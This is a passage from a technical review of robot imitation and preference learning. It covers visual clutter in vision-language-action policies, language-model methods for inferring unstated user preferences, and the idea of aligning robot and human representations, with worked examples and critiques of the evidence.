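The probe's benefit did not carry over to a second policy, OpenVLA. OpenVLA succeeded every time on an uncluttered stove, but clutter lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points with or without the probe. Each result is based on about 15 runs, so a single run changes the success rate by almost 7 points. GPT-4o also often overlooked some of the clutter, especially the pot lids on the stovetop.

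In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) used a program that reads the target and destination directly from the instruction, without a general-purpose language model or a probe. Given "put spoon on towel", it protects the spoon, the towel and the robot, then paints out objects from a list of likely clutter, such as forks and spatulas. Because segmentation software may label a spatula as a spoon, the program scores each candidate. It computes $g$, the confidence that the object is the target minus the confidence that it is clutter, then multiplies $1+g$ by the target confidence and keeps the object with the highest score. A spatula that the software rates 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula scores (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. A real spoon rated 0.8, with no competing label, would score 1.8 × 0.8 =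 1.44.

In simulation, with 18 distractors resembling the spoon, painting out the distractors raised $\pi_0$'s success from 43.0% to 77.5% over 200 runs. When the program filled the gaps with a flat average colour instead of a realistic background, success was only 56.5%, which suggests that visible patches also disturb the policy. In a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the edited images made the policy consistently worse. A moderate amount of clutter had slightly helped the unaided policy in that task, possibly because it resembled the scenes in its training data. The program also computes the clean background once, at the start, so the image becomes wrong if anyone moves a painted-out object.

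*DIVA* (2026) weakens the irrelevant regions in the image and in the network's internal representation instead of removing them. It preserves all the candidate objects at the start of a run, and later only the object in the gripper and its destination.

When a program paints an object out of the robot's camera image, the object is still on the table and the arm can still hit it. Hancock and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing distractors that did not affect the path the robot had to take, but a home may contain objects that do. *StageCraft* (2026) instead has the objects physically moved before the policy starts. It uses ten recorded runs to estimate which sets of objects the policy can tolerate, and in real-world tests on three tasks it raised the success of two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA, by 40 points on average. The paper also reports that current vision-language models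 gave inconsistent and often wrong answers when left to reason freely about which objects would cause trouble. That is not surprising, since a general-purpose model may have learned what a spoon is for but has no information about which objects a particular policy reacts to. BYOVLA gets that information from its probe and StageCraft gets it from the recorded runs, while LGA does not need it because it trains a new policy for each task.

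## What if the instruction leaves out something the user cares about?

Suppose a user tells a robot to "throw away the can" and assumes it will avoid electronics on the way. LGA's language model receives only the instruction, so it selects the can and the bin, and the mask hides everything else, including a laptop on the floor. The user's demonstrations go around the laptop, but with the laptop hidden, the scenes where the user made a detour look the same as those where the user went straight. The policy therefore learns a compromise between the two paths.

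In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) treat a difference between two demonstrations with the same abstraction as evidence that something outside the abstraction may have mattered to the user. Their method, PLGA, has GPT-4 guess what it was and rebuilds the mask with the guess included.

### From two demonstrations to a preference

PLGA takes pairs of demonstrations of the same instruction $\ell$. Call one pair $\tau$ and $\tau'$, starting from scenes $s$ and $s'$.

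1. The program checks whether the movements are far apart while the LGA abstractions are identical:

$$\|\tau-\tau'\|_2^2>\kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \hat f(s,\ell)=\hat f(s',\ell), \qquad \kappa=0.2.$$

2. If so, GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes share and what only one of them contains. It returns possible preferences, each with a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1.
3. The program computes the entropy of the scores, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low when one preference dominates and high when the scores are spread out.
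4. If $H$ is below a threshold $\epsilon=1.0$, the program adopts the preference with the highest score. Otherwise it asks the user to state the preference in words.
5. GPT-4 picks the relevant features again with the preference added to the instruction, and the policy trains on the new masks.

In the can example, one scene has a laptop on the floor and the other a shirt. GPT-4 might give "avoid electronics" a score of 0.8 and two other preferences 0.1 each. With natural logarithms,

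$$H=-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.1\ln 0.1+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.18+0.23+0.23=0.64,$$

so the program goes ahead without asking. For "pick up my favourite food", GPT-4 might score four foods 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Then

$$H=-(2\times 0.3\ln 0.3+2\times 0.2\ln 0.2)=0.72+0.64=1.37,$$

and the user gets a question.

The algorithm does not specify the base of the logarithm. The choice doesn't change the outcome in these two cases, where base 2 gives 0.92 and 1.97. But if GPT-4 is evenly split between two preferences, the entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms and exactly 1 with base 2, so the program picks a preference without asking in the first case and asks the user in the second.

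GPT-4 also writes the scores itself, and a preference it scores at 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that entropy was higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for widely shared ones (p = .005). But they chose the threshold of 1.0 from the same results, so this finding does not show how well that threshold would work on other tasks.

### Nine hidden preferences and one robot

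Peng and colleagues used nine scenarios in VIMA, three each for picking up, placing and sweeping, to test the version that never asks the user. Each scenario paired an instruction with an unstated preference that most people would share. For instance, a user who says "sweep the food into the sink" would want the robot to go around a hot stove. A scripted demonstrator produced 20 demonstrations per scenario, half of them in scenes where the preference affected the movement. The test scenes included objects or colours that satisfied the same preference but had not appeared in training.

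PLGA tended to beat both LGA and ordinary goal-conditioned cloning, but the gain was significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in nine on average at the 5% level, so the method probably does help in some scenarios. The size of the gain is much less certain. The researchers tested on only five scenes, so a single scene changes a policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, and they acknowledge that they may need more trials. The test conditions also favored the method, because the researchers chose preferences that GPT-4 should be able to guess.

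The second study involved personal preferences, with 12 people aged 18 to 29. Participants read six short background stories, such as one about having guests over for dinner, and specified what they wanted both by stating a preference in a sentence and by correcting the list of features that GPT-4 had produced from the instruction. Stating a preference was significantly less mentally demanding, frustrating and effortful. Peng and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since writing one sentence is less work than going through a list of objects and colours.

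Performance ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = .14), which the researchers interpret as no loss in quality. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Policies trained on the stated preferences did better than those trained on GPT-4's guesses, LGA's masks or the raw images, and the lead over LGA was significant. But the test scenes came from feature lists that the same participants had edited. The researchers treated these lists as ground truth, so any error in GPT-4's list that a participant overlooked became part of the correct answer. Peng and colleagues justify this choice with earlier research on people's ability to select features, including the DFA paper, but nobody in that paper's pilot did better than chance. The lists may still be the best available record of what the participants wanted, but a policy that agrees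 with them would not necessarily have satisfied its user.

In the real-world test, a person steered the Spot robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The researchers then replaced the shirt with trousers and the drill with a laptop, and the robot walked over the trousers and avoided the laptop. They report consistent success but give no success rate. Most failures again came from captioning.

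The policy had seen only a drill being avoided, yet it also avoided a laptop. This is a real generalisation that it could not have learned from the drill's appearance, but it does not confirm that the robot had the right preference. A drill differs from a shirt in being electrical, but also in being hard, heavy and expensive, and a laptop is at least hard and expensive. Testing the robot with a hardback book on the floor would have shown whether it was avoiding electronics or hard objects.

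### What a difference in movement can reveal

The first step of PLGA carries most of the risk, because people also vary their movements for no reason. Suppose a user repeats a movement of 21 steps and strays by 0.05 at each step. The distance between the two runs is $0.05\times\sqrt{21}=0.23$, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2 for inferring a preference. The algorithm squares the distance, which gives 0.05, below the threshold. But Peng and colleagues describe using the unsquared distance in their experiments, so a reader can't tell whether PLGA would treat this variation as a preference. The experiments did not expose the problem because their scripted demonstrator changed its behaviour only when a preference required it.

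More pairs also mean more false alarms. Twenty demonstrations with the same abstraction form 190 pairs, and if 1% of them differ that much by accident, the program will search about twice for a preference that doesn't exist. GPT-4 is unlikely to correct the mistake, because it is prompted for the preferences most likely "to have caused the difference in the user's behavior", with scores that must add up to 1, and is not invited to answer "no preference".

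The prompt also leaves out the user's movements. GPT-4 is told that one scene contained a laptop and that the user took a different path, but not whether the path led around the laptop or straight to it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PLGA ignores how the behaviour changed and suggest adding that information.

Comparing whole groups of demonstrations would be safer than comparing pairs. Suppose a user takes the long way round half the time, at random. A run with the laptop and a run without it will differ half the time, and each pair that differs will look like evidence of a preference. But the chance that this user takes the long way in all ten runs with the laptop and in none of the ten without it is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. The nine scenarios had ten demonstrations of each kind, but PLGA's test uses only two at a time. Even a perfect split between the groups would not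 show why the user avoids the laptop, or whether it simply blocked the way.

Merker and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from variation. Their robot treats it as a sign that the user neglected the feature, and asks the user about it. The two inferences are compatible because movement that changes with the scene is evidence of a preference, while movement that changes regardless of the scene suggests that the user was indifferent or not paying attention.

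Demonstrations alone cannot separate indifference from inattention. In Merker and colleagues' model, the probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ over the run, $\theta_i$ is how much the user cares about it and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the user demonstrates it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the probability. A user who cares a lot but demonstrates carelessly ($\theta=10$, $\beta=0.1$) is indistinguishable from one who cares ten times less but demonstrates carefully ($\theta=1$, $\beta=1$), however many runs either of them records. Someone has to ask.

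Their method still risks asking the wrong question or none at all. In simulation, demonstrators who ignored the cup's height above the table often still kept it low while attending to the other features, so asking about height helped little. When the scene contained irrelevant objects, GPT-5.2 first removed every feature that a typical person would not consider necessary. This keeps the questions short, but a user with an unusual concern, such as the fork on the table, would never be asked about it.

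A robot can also learn to recognise a preference from movement. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains one model, on tasks with labelled demonstrations, both to carry out a stated preference and to recognise the preference in a demonstration. The model then labels the demonstrations of a new task. On a real robot, with transfers such as air hockey to billiards, the labels were 96.4% accurate on average, and training on them raised the rate at which the robot followed the requested preference from 52.5% to 92.5%. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the improvement depended on matching each movement to the right preference. Unlike PLGA, this method uses the movement itself, but it would probably miss a preference unlike any that people had labelled.

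### Comparing the person with the robot

PLGA compares a person's behaviour in two scenes. ALGAE, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, compares a person and a robot in the same scene and gives the language model both movements. ALGAE learns a reward function instead of a mask. The reward for a run is a weighted sum of features, $R_\theta(\tau)=\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$. ALGAE assumes that people choose a run with probability proportional to $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))$, so they usually choose good runs but sometimes choose worse ones.

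Suppose the only feature so far is path length, with a weight of −1. A direct path of 4 metres scores −4 and a detour of 6 metres scores −6, so under the model the direct path is $e^2\approx7$ times as likely. But the user takes the detour. ALGAE then runs the following loop.

1. The robot computes its own best path under the current reward, here the direct one.
2. GPT-4o receives the user's path and the robot's, with the robot's marked as incorrect, and names one new feature that explains the difference, such as passing close to the laptop.
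3. GPT-4o writes code that computes the feature.
4. A standard procedure called inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.
5. If the robot's new best path is close enough to the user's, the loop ends. If not, it starts again.

If the new feature is 1 for the direct path and 0 for the detour, and has a weight of −5, the direct path scores −9 and the detour still scores −6. The detour is now $e^3\approx20$ times as likely as the direct path.

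Peng and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm carrying a mug, hiding one preference at a time. The table gives the reward for the robot's chosen path after the goal moved, scaled from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best).

| Hidden preference | ALGAE | GPT-4o writes features and weights | GPT-4o writes all features at once | Learning from the raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
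| Keep away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Keep the mug near the table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Keep the mug upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Keep away from the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state did no better than choosing a path at random, which strongly supports giving the reward a short list of meaningful features. The evidence that comparing the two movements helps is weaker. The laptop result clearly favours ALGAE, but the standard errors elsewhere are large (up to 0.17 over three repetitions), and in the last row GPT-4o did as well from the task description alone.

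In these experiments, the program also decided when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which a robot in a home would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a user could judge the path instead, but they did not test this. ALGAE also works only when the language model's assumptions about what matters match the user's.

Hwang and colleagues use a similar comparison in Masked IRL to interpret vague instructions. When a user says only "stay away", GPT-5 receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration differs from the shortest path mainly by passing further from a laptop, the model changes the instruction to "stay away from the laptop". When several readings fit, it returns all of them.

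The test covered six simple preferences (staying close to or away from a table, a laptop or a person). Each instruction left out either the object or the direction. The model's answers included the right reading 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 42% of the time, since it would pick from three objects in one case and two directions in the other.

The clearer instructions also improved the relevance masks described in the previous section. About 30% of the numbers the masks kept were irrelevant, down from 47%. The masks missed 12% of the relevant numbers, up from 9%, a change small enough to be noise. On unfamiliar preferences, the rewards trained with clarified instructions and masks picked the better of two runs 21.4% more often than a model with neither. But Hwang and colleagues trained on the clarifications from the best of five attempts, and a robot in use could not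 tell which attempt was the most accurate.

### How far does the preference extend?

Besides identifying the feature that explains a demonstration, the robot has to work out which other objects the preference covers. Someone who packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook may want all art supplies packed, or only those two things. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) has a language model contrast the user's demonstrations with ordinary movements and summarise the intent in a phrase such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model picks out those that serve that intent, and the program treats each of these as if it were an object from training. Modelling clay then counts as a paintbrush, but a toothbrush doesn't, although its name and shape are much closer to a paintbrush's.

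In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the resulting rewards picked the run that the user would prefer more often than rewards that matched objects by appearance or name. The improvement over the next best method was 20% in the two harder tasks and 7% in the others. A language model that matched objects without the inferred intent wrongly rejected more of them. The weak point, which Amin and colleagues note, is that the model can vary unpredictably in how broadly it phrases an intent. Their method also doesn't measure its uncertainty or withhold a guess.

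ALGAE has a related problem, because it can add features but cannot widen or remove them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method called FLEX that does all three when the user objects in words. After a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance to the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a wooden bowl.

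Seven grid-world scenarios each had a different fault in the starting features. ALGAE earned a perfect normalised reward of 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow and 0.69 when all three faults occurred together. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in every scenario. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole feature list in one go gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

In a 12-person study, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding what they meant. But the researchers had chosen each preference in advance, such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee, so no participant tried to teach the robot a preference of their own. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. New benchmarks may not fill this gap soon. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tests personalised manipulation with 37 preferences, but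 it gives the robot each one in words and doesn't test whether the robot can infer preferences from past interactions.

Asking users for their reasons is another way to learn which feature matters. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards on pairs of simulated runs in which the preferred run always moved the larger of two cubes. In each task the larger cube was always the same colour. One of their methods, ReCouPLe-EC, also received a reason, "the cube is larger". It turns the reason into a direction $\psi$ in the network's internal space and splits the description $\phi$ of each run into two parts:

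$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

If $\phi=(3,4)$ and $\psi=(1,0)$, then $\phi$ splits into $(3,0)$, which is parallel to $\psi$, and $(0,4)$, which is perpendicular to it. Training makes the first part explain the user's choice and penalises any difference between the two runs in the reward from the second part. Colour can then help explain the choice only if the network has mixed it into the direction for size.

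The researchers then swapped the colours. In a picking task with camera images, an ordinary reward model trained on this task and a second task chose the right run only 16.7% of the time, far below chance, because it still relied on colour. ReCouPLe-EC reached 70.7%. The instruction had mentioned the larger cube all along, so naming the relevant feature was not enough to make the reward depend on it.

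A program wrote the reasons, and real users may give vague or mistaken ones. But users might not need to give many. In a version of the picking task without images, accuracy after the colour swap was 82.0% when every pair came with a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did. A model trained without reasons on that task alone reached 54.0%.

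## Are these failures a mismatch between human and robot representations?

The owner who asks for a glass mug is thinking about a mug and where it stands, but the robot's policy also responds to the material. Bobu and colleagues argue that many failures in robot learning come from this kind of mismatch between the person's *representation* and the robot's. A representation is an internal description of what matters in the scene, which the person or robot uses to make decisions. *Representation alignment* is the degree to which the robot's representation captures what the person's does and leaves out the rest.

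A demonstrator chooses actions using the human representation, written $\phi_H$. The training procedure then fits those actions to the robot's representation, $\phi_R$, as though the demonstrator had been using that one. If $\phi_R$ lacks something the person reacted to, such as a laptop on the floor, the robot can't reproduce the behaviour. If it contains something extra, such as the mug's material, the policy may come to depend on it. Bobu and colleagues conclude that engineers should work on the match directly, as well as on the task, and they set four requirements for $\phi_R$:

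1. It captures everything relevant to the task. A robot rewarded only for the dust it collects can dump the dust and sweep it up again, because its representation leaves out the dust it adds to the floor.
2. It leaves out what is irrelevant.
3. Learning it takes little of the person's time and effort.
4. People can understand it well enough to check what the robot has learned.

### Scoring the match

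Their measure combines the first three requirements:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{\mathbf{s}}\big\|F^\top\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R)-\phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\big\|_2^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R).$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is a sequence of states of the world, $\mathbf{o}_R$ is what the robot's sensors record, and $\mathbf{o}_H$ is what the person perceives. The matrix $F$ translates the robot's representation into the person's, and the sum is the squared error of the best translation. This error is zero if some $F$ recovers the person's representation exactly.

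The translation has to be linear because of the third requirement. A large neural network could extract a mug's shape from raw pixels, so without this limit a camera image would count as almost perfectly aligned. But training such a network would usually take far more labels from the person than fitting a linear map. The last term covers the second requirement, where $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is how many numbers the robot's representation contains and $\lambda$ is a weight the designer chooses. Explainability has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that a good translation provides it with little extra work, since the robot can show people examples labelled with its estimate of their representation.

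Suppose an owner cares only about shape. Code a square as +1 and a circle as −1, and red as +1 and blue as −1, so that $\phi_H$ is the shape number alone. With $\lambda=0.1$, three robots get these scores on two sets of four objects:

| What the robot represents | Error, all four combinations | Score | Error, two red squares and two blue circles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
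| Shape and colour | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Colour | 4 | −4.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the first set, colour gives no information about shape, so the best $F$ for the colour-only robot is 0, with an error of 1 on each object. In the second set, colour predicts shape perfectly, so the colour-only robot ties with the shape-only robot and does better than the robot that represents both. Adding one red circle to the second set raises the colour-only robot's error from 0 to 3.2.

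The formula sums over every possible sequence of states, including those that separate shape from colour. In practice, researchers have to compute the score on a sample, and a sample taken from the training demonstrations will contain the same correlation that misled the policy. Averaging the errors, as researchers usually do, also hides rare cases that separate the two features, as it did with the training loss in the red-square example. With 999 matching objects and one red circle, the colour-only robot's average error is only 0.004, so it would again rank above the robot that represents both features.

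The weight $\lambda$ also has to be chosen carefully. In the first set, a robot that represents nothing has an error of 4, so with $\lambda$ above 4 it outscores the robot that represents shape. When Bobu and colleagues recomputed two earlier studies with their measure, they set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. The penalty for a representation of 27 numbers is then only 0.0027, so leaving out irrelevant features probably had little effect on the scores.

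### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and sorted the representations that robots use into four kinds. The table gives their assessment and splits the third kind by whether people guide the learning.

| Representation | Does it contain what the person cares about? | Size | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations, such as camera images | Yes, but it is hard to extract | Very large | No |
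| A list of named features | Only if the list is complete | Grows with each feature | Yes |
| A network's internal features, learned without human guidance | Only if the network separates the right factors | Small by design | Perhaps, for the designer |
| A network's internal features, learned with human guidance | More often | Small by design | Perhaps, for the designer |
| A graph of objects and their relations | Only if the graph is complete | Links can grow with the square of the number of objects | Yes |

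Ordinary behavioural cloning from images belongs in the first row, and the feature list that ALGAE builds belongs in the second. Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure improves alignment but always requires more human effort. Learning from raw observations takes many demonstrations, and someone has to write and extend a feature list or a graph. With unguided learning, the designer must instead invent a training exercise that happens to bring out the right features.

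Only a few studies had measured alignment. The survey describes three, none of which covers graphs, and each shares an author with the survey. Tucker, Zhou and Shah found that features learned with human guidance were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people taught a robot arm features one at a time, such as its distance from a laptop. Rewards built on those features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw observations, but the errors were comparable when the taught features were noisy. The researchers tested on 10,000 states sampled evenly from everything the arm could reach, many of them far from the training data, which guards against the problem in the toy example. The same problem still arose during training, where correlations between the arm's positions and orientations made it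 so hard to learn from both that the researchers reported results for one or the other.

The third study, *SIRL* (2023), asked ten people to pick the two most similar of three simulated arm movements, 100 times each. The researchers trained a network to place similar movements close together, froze it, and fitted a linear map from its output to the true features. The trained network's output was twice as predictive of those features as an untrained network's (p < .0001), and rewards learned from it agreed with people's preferences more often (p = .025). In simulation, networks pretrained on people's preferences between movements often did worse than untrained ones. The researchers suspect that networks trained on preferences learn features that merely correlate with what people want. These results support teaching the representation separately from the task.

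In the arm studies, however, the "human" representation was a formula the researchers wrote, such as the gripper's distance from the table. SIRL's participants heard a description of the two features before they answered any questions. The results therefore show that a robot can recover features the researchers had in mind, which is easier than recovering whatever features an owner has in mind.

### Do aligned representations generalise better?

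The best evidence that models with more human-like representations are more robust comes from image recognition. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Models that agreed more with people performed better on sketches, paintings and deliberately difficult photographs, even after the researchers corrected for ordinary accuracy.

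Learning from a few examples had a U-shaped relationship with alignment, which their theory had predicted. Treat each similarity judgment that a person passes to a model as one bit, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model's own representation disagrees with it. The useful information per judgment is

$$C=1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon).$$

This is 0.53 bits when the model disagrees 10% of the time and zero when it disagrees 50% of the time. It rises back to 0.53 bits at 90%, because a model that reliably disagrees can learn to reverse what it receives. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary.

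A correlation across models can't establish that alignment causes the improvement. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) comes closer because it fine-tuned models to match human similarity judgments. This improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, and when the models had only one labelled example per class. The link is weaker for images that an attacker has altered to fool a model. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 models and found only a weak overall correlation between alignment and resistance to such attacks, although benchmarks of sensitivity to texture or shape predicted resistance well.

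These studies measure how closely a network's representations resemble those of people in general. Even a network that distinguished glass from ceramic exactly as people do would have no information about whether this owner wants the robot to treat the two materials differently.

Much recent robotics research, including *HARP-VLA* (2026) and *LACE* (2026), uses "alignment" to mean bringing a network's features for videos of human hands closer to its features for videos of robot arms doing the same thing. This can reduce reliance on irrelevant objects. In *LACE*, only the human demonstrations contained a particular distractor, and the robot succeeded 65% of the time with that distractor present, compared with 0% without the alignment. But these methods match features across videos of human and robot bodies without asking people what they think matters.

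Many engineers use "representation alignment" in a third sense, to mean training a robot policy to imitate the internal features of a strong vision model, called the teacher. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, tested 11 off-the-shelf teachers on $\pi_{0.5}$ in 16 simulated tasks. None raised success by more than 1 point in familiar scenes, and all lowered it by 10 to 39 points in scenes with distractors and new textures and lighting. How well a teacher recognised objects did not predict whether it helped.

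What did predict it was whether the teacher grouped scenes that call for the same action. For each scene, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours according to the teacher. They then computed

$$1-\frac{\text{average difference in the expert's next actions, scene to neighbours}}{\text{average difference, scene to random scenes from the same task}}.$$

A value near 1 means neighbours require nearly identical actions, and 0 means their actions are no more alike than those of random scenes. In the altered scenes, this value correlated strongly with the resulting policy's success (r = 0.87). In familiar scenes, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = 0.49). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow range of success rates in familiar scenes, but familiar scenes also offer fewer chances to separate a relevant feature from its correlates.

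The measure uses the demonstrator's actions as a proxy for what matters, so it doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts. However, it compares policies with vision models, and it has not shown that copying a person's own representation makes a robot generalise better.

### Where would the person's representation come from?

The formula treats $\phi_H$ as a fixed function, but people seem to build a new one for each problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a planner picks the subset $c$ of a scene's elements that maximises

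$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan made by considering only those elements, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well it works in the real scene, and $|c|$ is the number of elements. They had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings tracked the model's predictions. An obstacle could be important in one maze and go almost unnoticed in the next, depending on the route.

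Bobu and colleagues partly allow for this, since they define $\phi_H$ relative to a task. To handle several people, they suggest combining everyone's representations, aligning with each person separately, or starting from the combination and then specialising. The combined representation conflicts with their own second requirement. If one owner cares about a mug's material and another does not, it includes material, and the second owner's robot can fail again.

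The pilot for the DFA study suggested that people may also be unable to report their representation. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) notes that people are imprecise when they label a feature with numbers, which fitting $F$ directly would require. The maze results are more hopeful, because people's reports of what they had noticed were informative, and so were their answers about which of two obstacles had been in the maze.

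Researchers can also infer a person's representation from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified version of the scene, then infers from a person's choices what they were attending to. One of its examples is a decision-maker who tends to ignore ice. The method recovers the representation a person actually uses, so a robot that copied it would also ignore the ice.

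Even if $\phi_H$ were fixed and people could report it, nobody could maximise the score directly, because that would require knowing the person's representation in every possible state and searching every possible $\phi_R$. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical solution and propose the formula as a standard for judging approximations. One approximation is to ask people similarity questions, as SIRL does. Another is to watch for human input that the robot's features cannot explain, although a robot can wrongly blame a careless demonstrator when it is missing a feature.

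### A policy can represent the right feature and not use it

The first term of the score measures only whether a linear map can recover the task-relevant features from the network's representation, so a network can do well on it and still act on other features.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds always over land. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, it was right 38.4% of the time. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were balanced, greatly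 reduced the problem. Retraining cannot always recover the relevant feature, because the network learned it much less well when the irrelevant cue was very simple, the relevant one was hard and the two always occurred together.

Robot policies show a similar split between what they encode and what they act on. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a simulated scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. Four policies went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. On real robots, two of the policies went for the old object in 81% and 94% of trials. Yet a linear classifier could read the newly requested object from the policies' internal features. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ behaves similarly. It attempts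 the task only when the instruction includes an object's name, but changing the name does not change where the arm ends up.

Steering a policy through its representation is also harder than reading the representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the direction inside a policy's network that encoded a physical quantity and pushed the network's state along it. This produced at most three quarters of the intended effect unless the push accounted for how the policy turns its features into actions.

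A defender of the framing can argue that these networks were never fully aligned, because they fail the second requirement by also encoding the background and the familiar scene. A robot that represents only shape cannot misuse colour. This defence works for a robot with one task. But Bobu and Peng accept that a representation meant for many tasks will contain features that are irrelevant to any one of them, and that correlations among those features could mislead the robot. They suggest selecting the relevant subset for each task. LGA's mask does this, with the risks that a wrong mask brings.

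The defender could also ask for a better measure. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the policies' features cluster by scene instead of by object. A linear map can still find the object in such features, but a nearest-neighbour measure like Zhang and colleagues' would probably detect the change.

### When the robot knows more than the person

Suppose the robot has a thermal camera and can detect that a mug is too hot to hand over, which the owner can't see. If the owner's representation contains only shape, a robot that represents shape and temperature scores −0.2 in the toy example, lower than the −0.1 for a robot that represents only shape. The formula penalizes temperature, which is useful here, just as it would penalize an irrelevant detail.

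Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may see or know something that the person does not. They suggest that the robot should then teach the person, for instance by showing examples labelled with its own estimate of what matters, until the two share a more complete representation. Merker and colleagues' robot does something similar when it names a feature that its teacher has neglected, though the teacher already knew about the feature. Bobu and colleagues' proposal changes the target of alignment to what the owner would care about if better informed, which no one can measure in advance.

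### What the framing adds

A *spurious correlation* is a property of the training data, and *goal misgeneralization* describes an agent's behaviour in a new environment. The mismatch framing compares the robot's representation with a person's, which explains why the same reliance on material is a fault in one home and correct in another. It also covers cases where the robot's representation lacks something its owner cares about, even if the robot has not learned a spurious correlation, as with the robot that drives over a laptop because its mask hides the floor.

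The claim that these failures are representation mismatches risks being true by definition. If "irrelevant" means whatever the user wants the robot to ignore, then every failure caused by an irrelevant feature is a mismatch with the user. The claim can be tested only if someone measures the representation separately from the failure. When that is done, a failure like the waterbird network's turns out to lie mostly in how the network uses what it represents, so rebuilding the whole representation would be the wrong repair.

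When the representation is at fault, the mismatch framing helps match the repair to the fault, as FLEX does by adding, widening or removing a feature. The grid-world tests in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* included a method that starts from a long list of features and can only delete them. It earned a perfect normalised reward of 1.00 when surplus features were the only fault, but 0.43 when a relevant feature was also missing.

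## Can a robot tell from a person's corrections that its features are wrong?

FLEX needs the user to describe the problem in words. Someone standing next to a robot arm may instead push it without naming a feature. If the arm carries a cup too high above the table, for example, the person presses it down, and the robot has to infer the reason from the force.

Robots that learn from pushes usually score a movement by a short list of features with a weight on each, as ALGAE does. Most of the research on pushes uses a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the robot plans the path with the lowest score. A push bends the planned path $\xi_R$ into a new path $\xi_H$, and the robot changes its weights $\theta$ to

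$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

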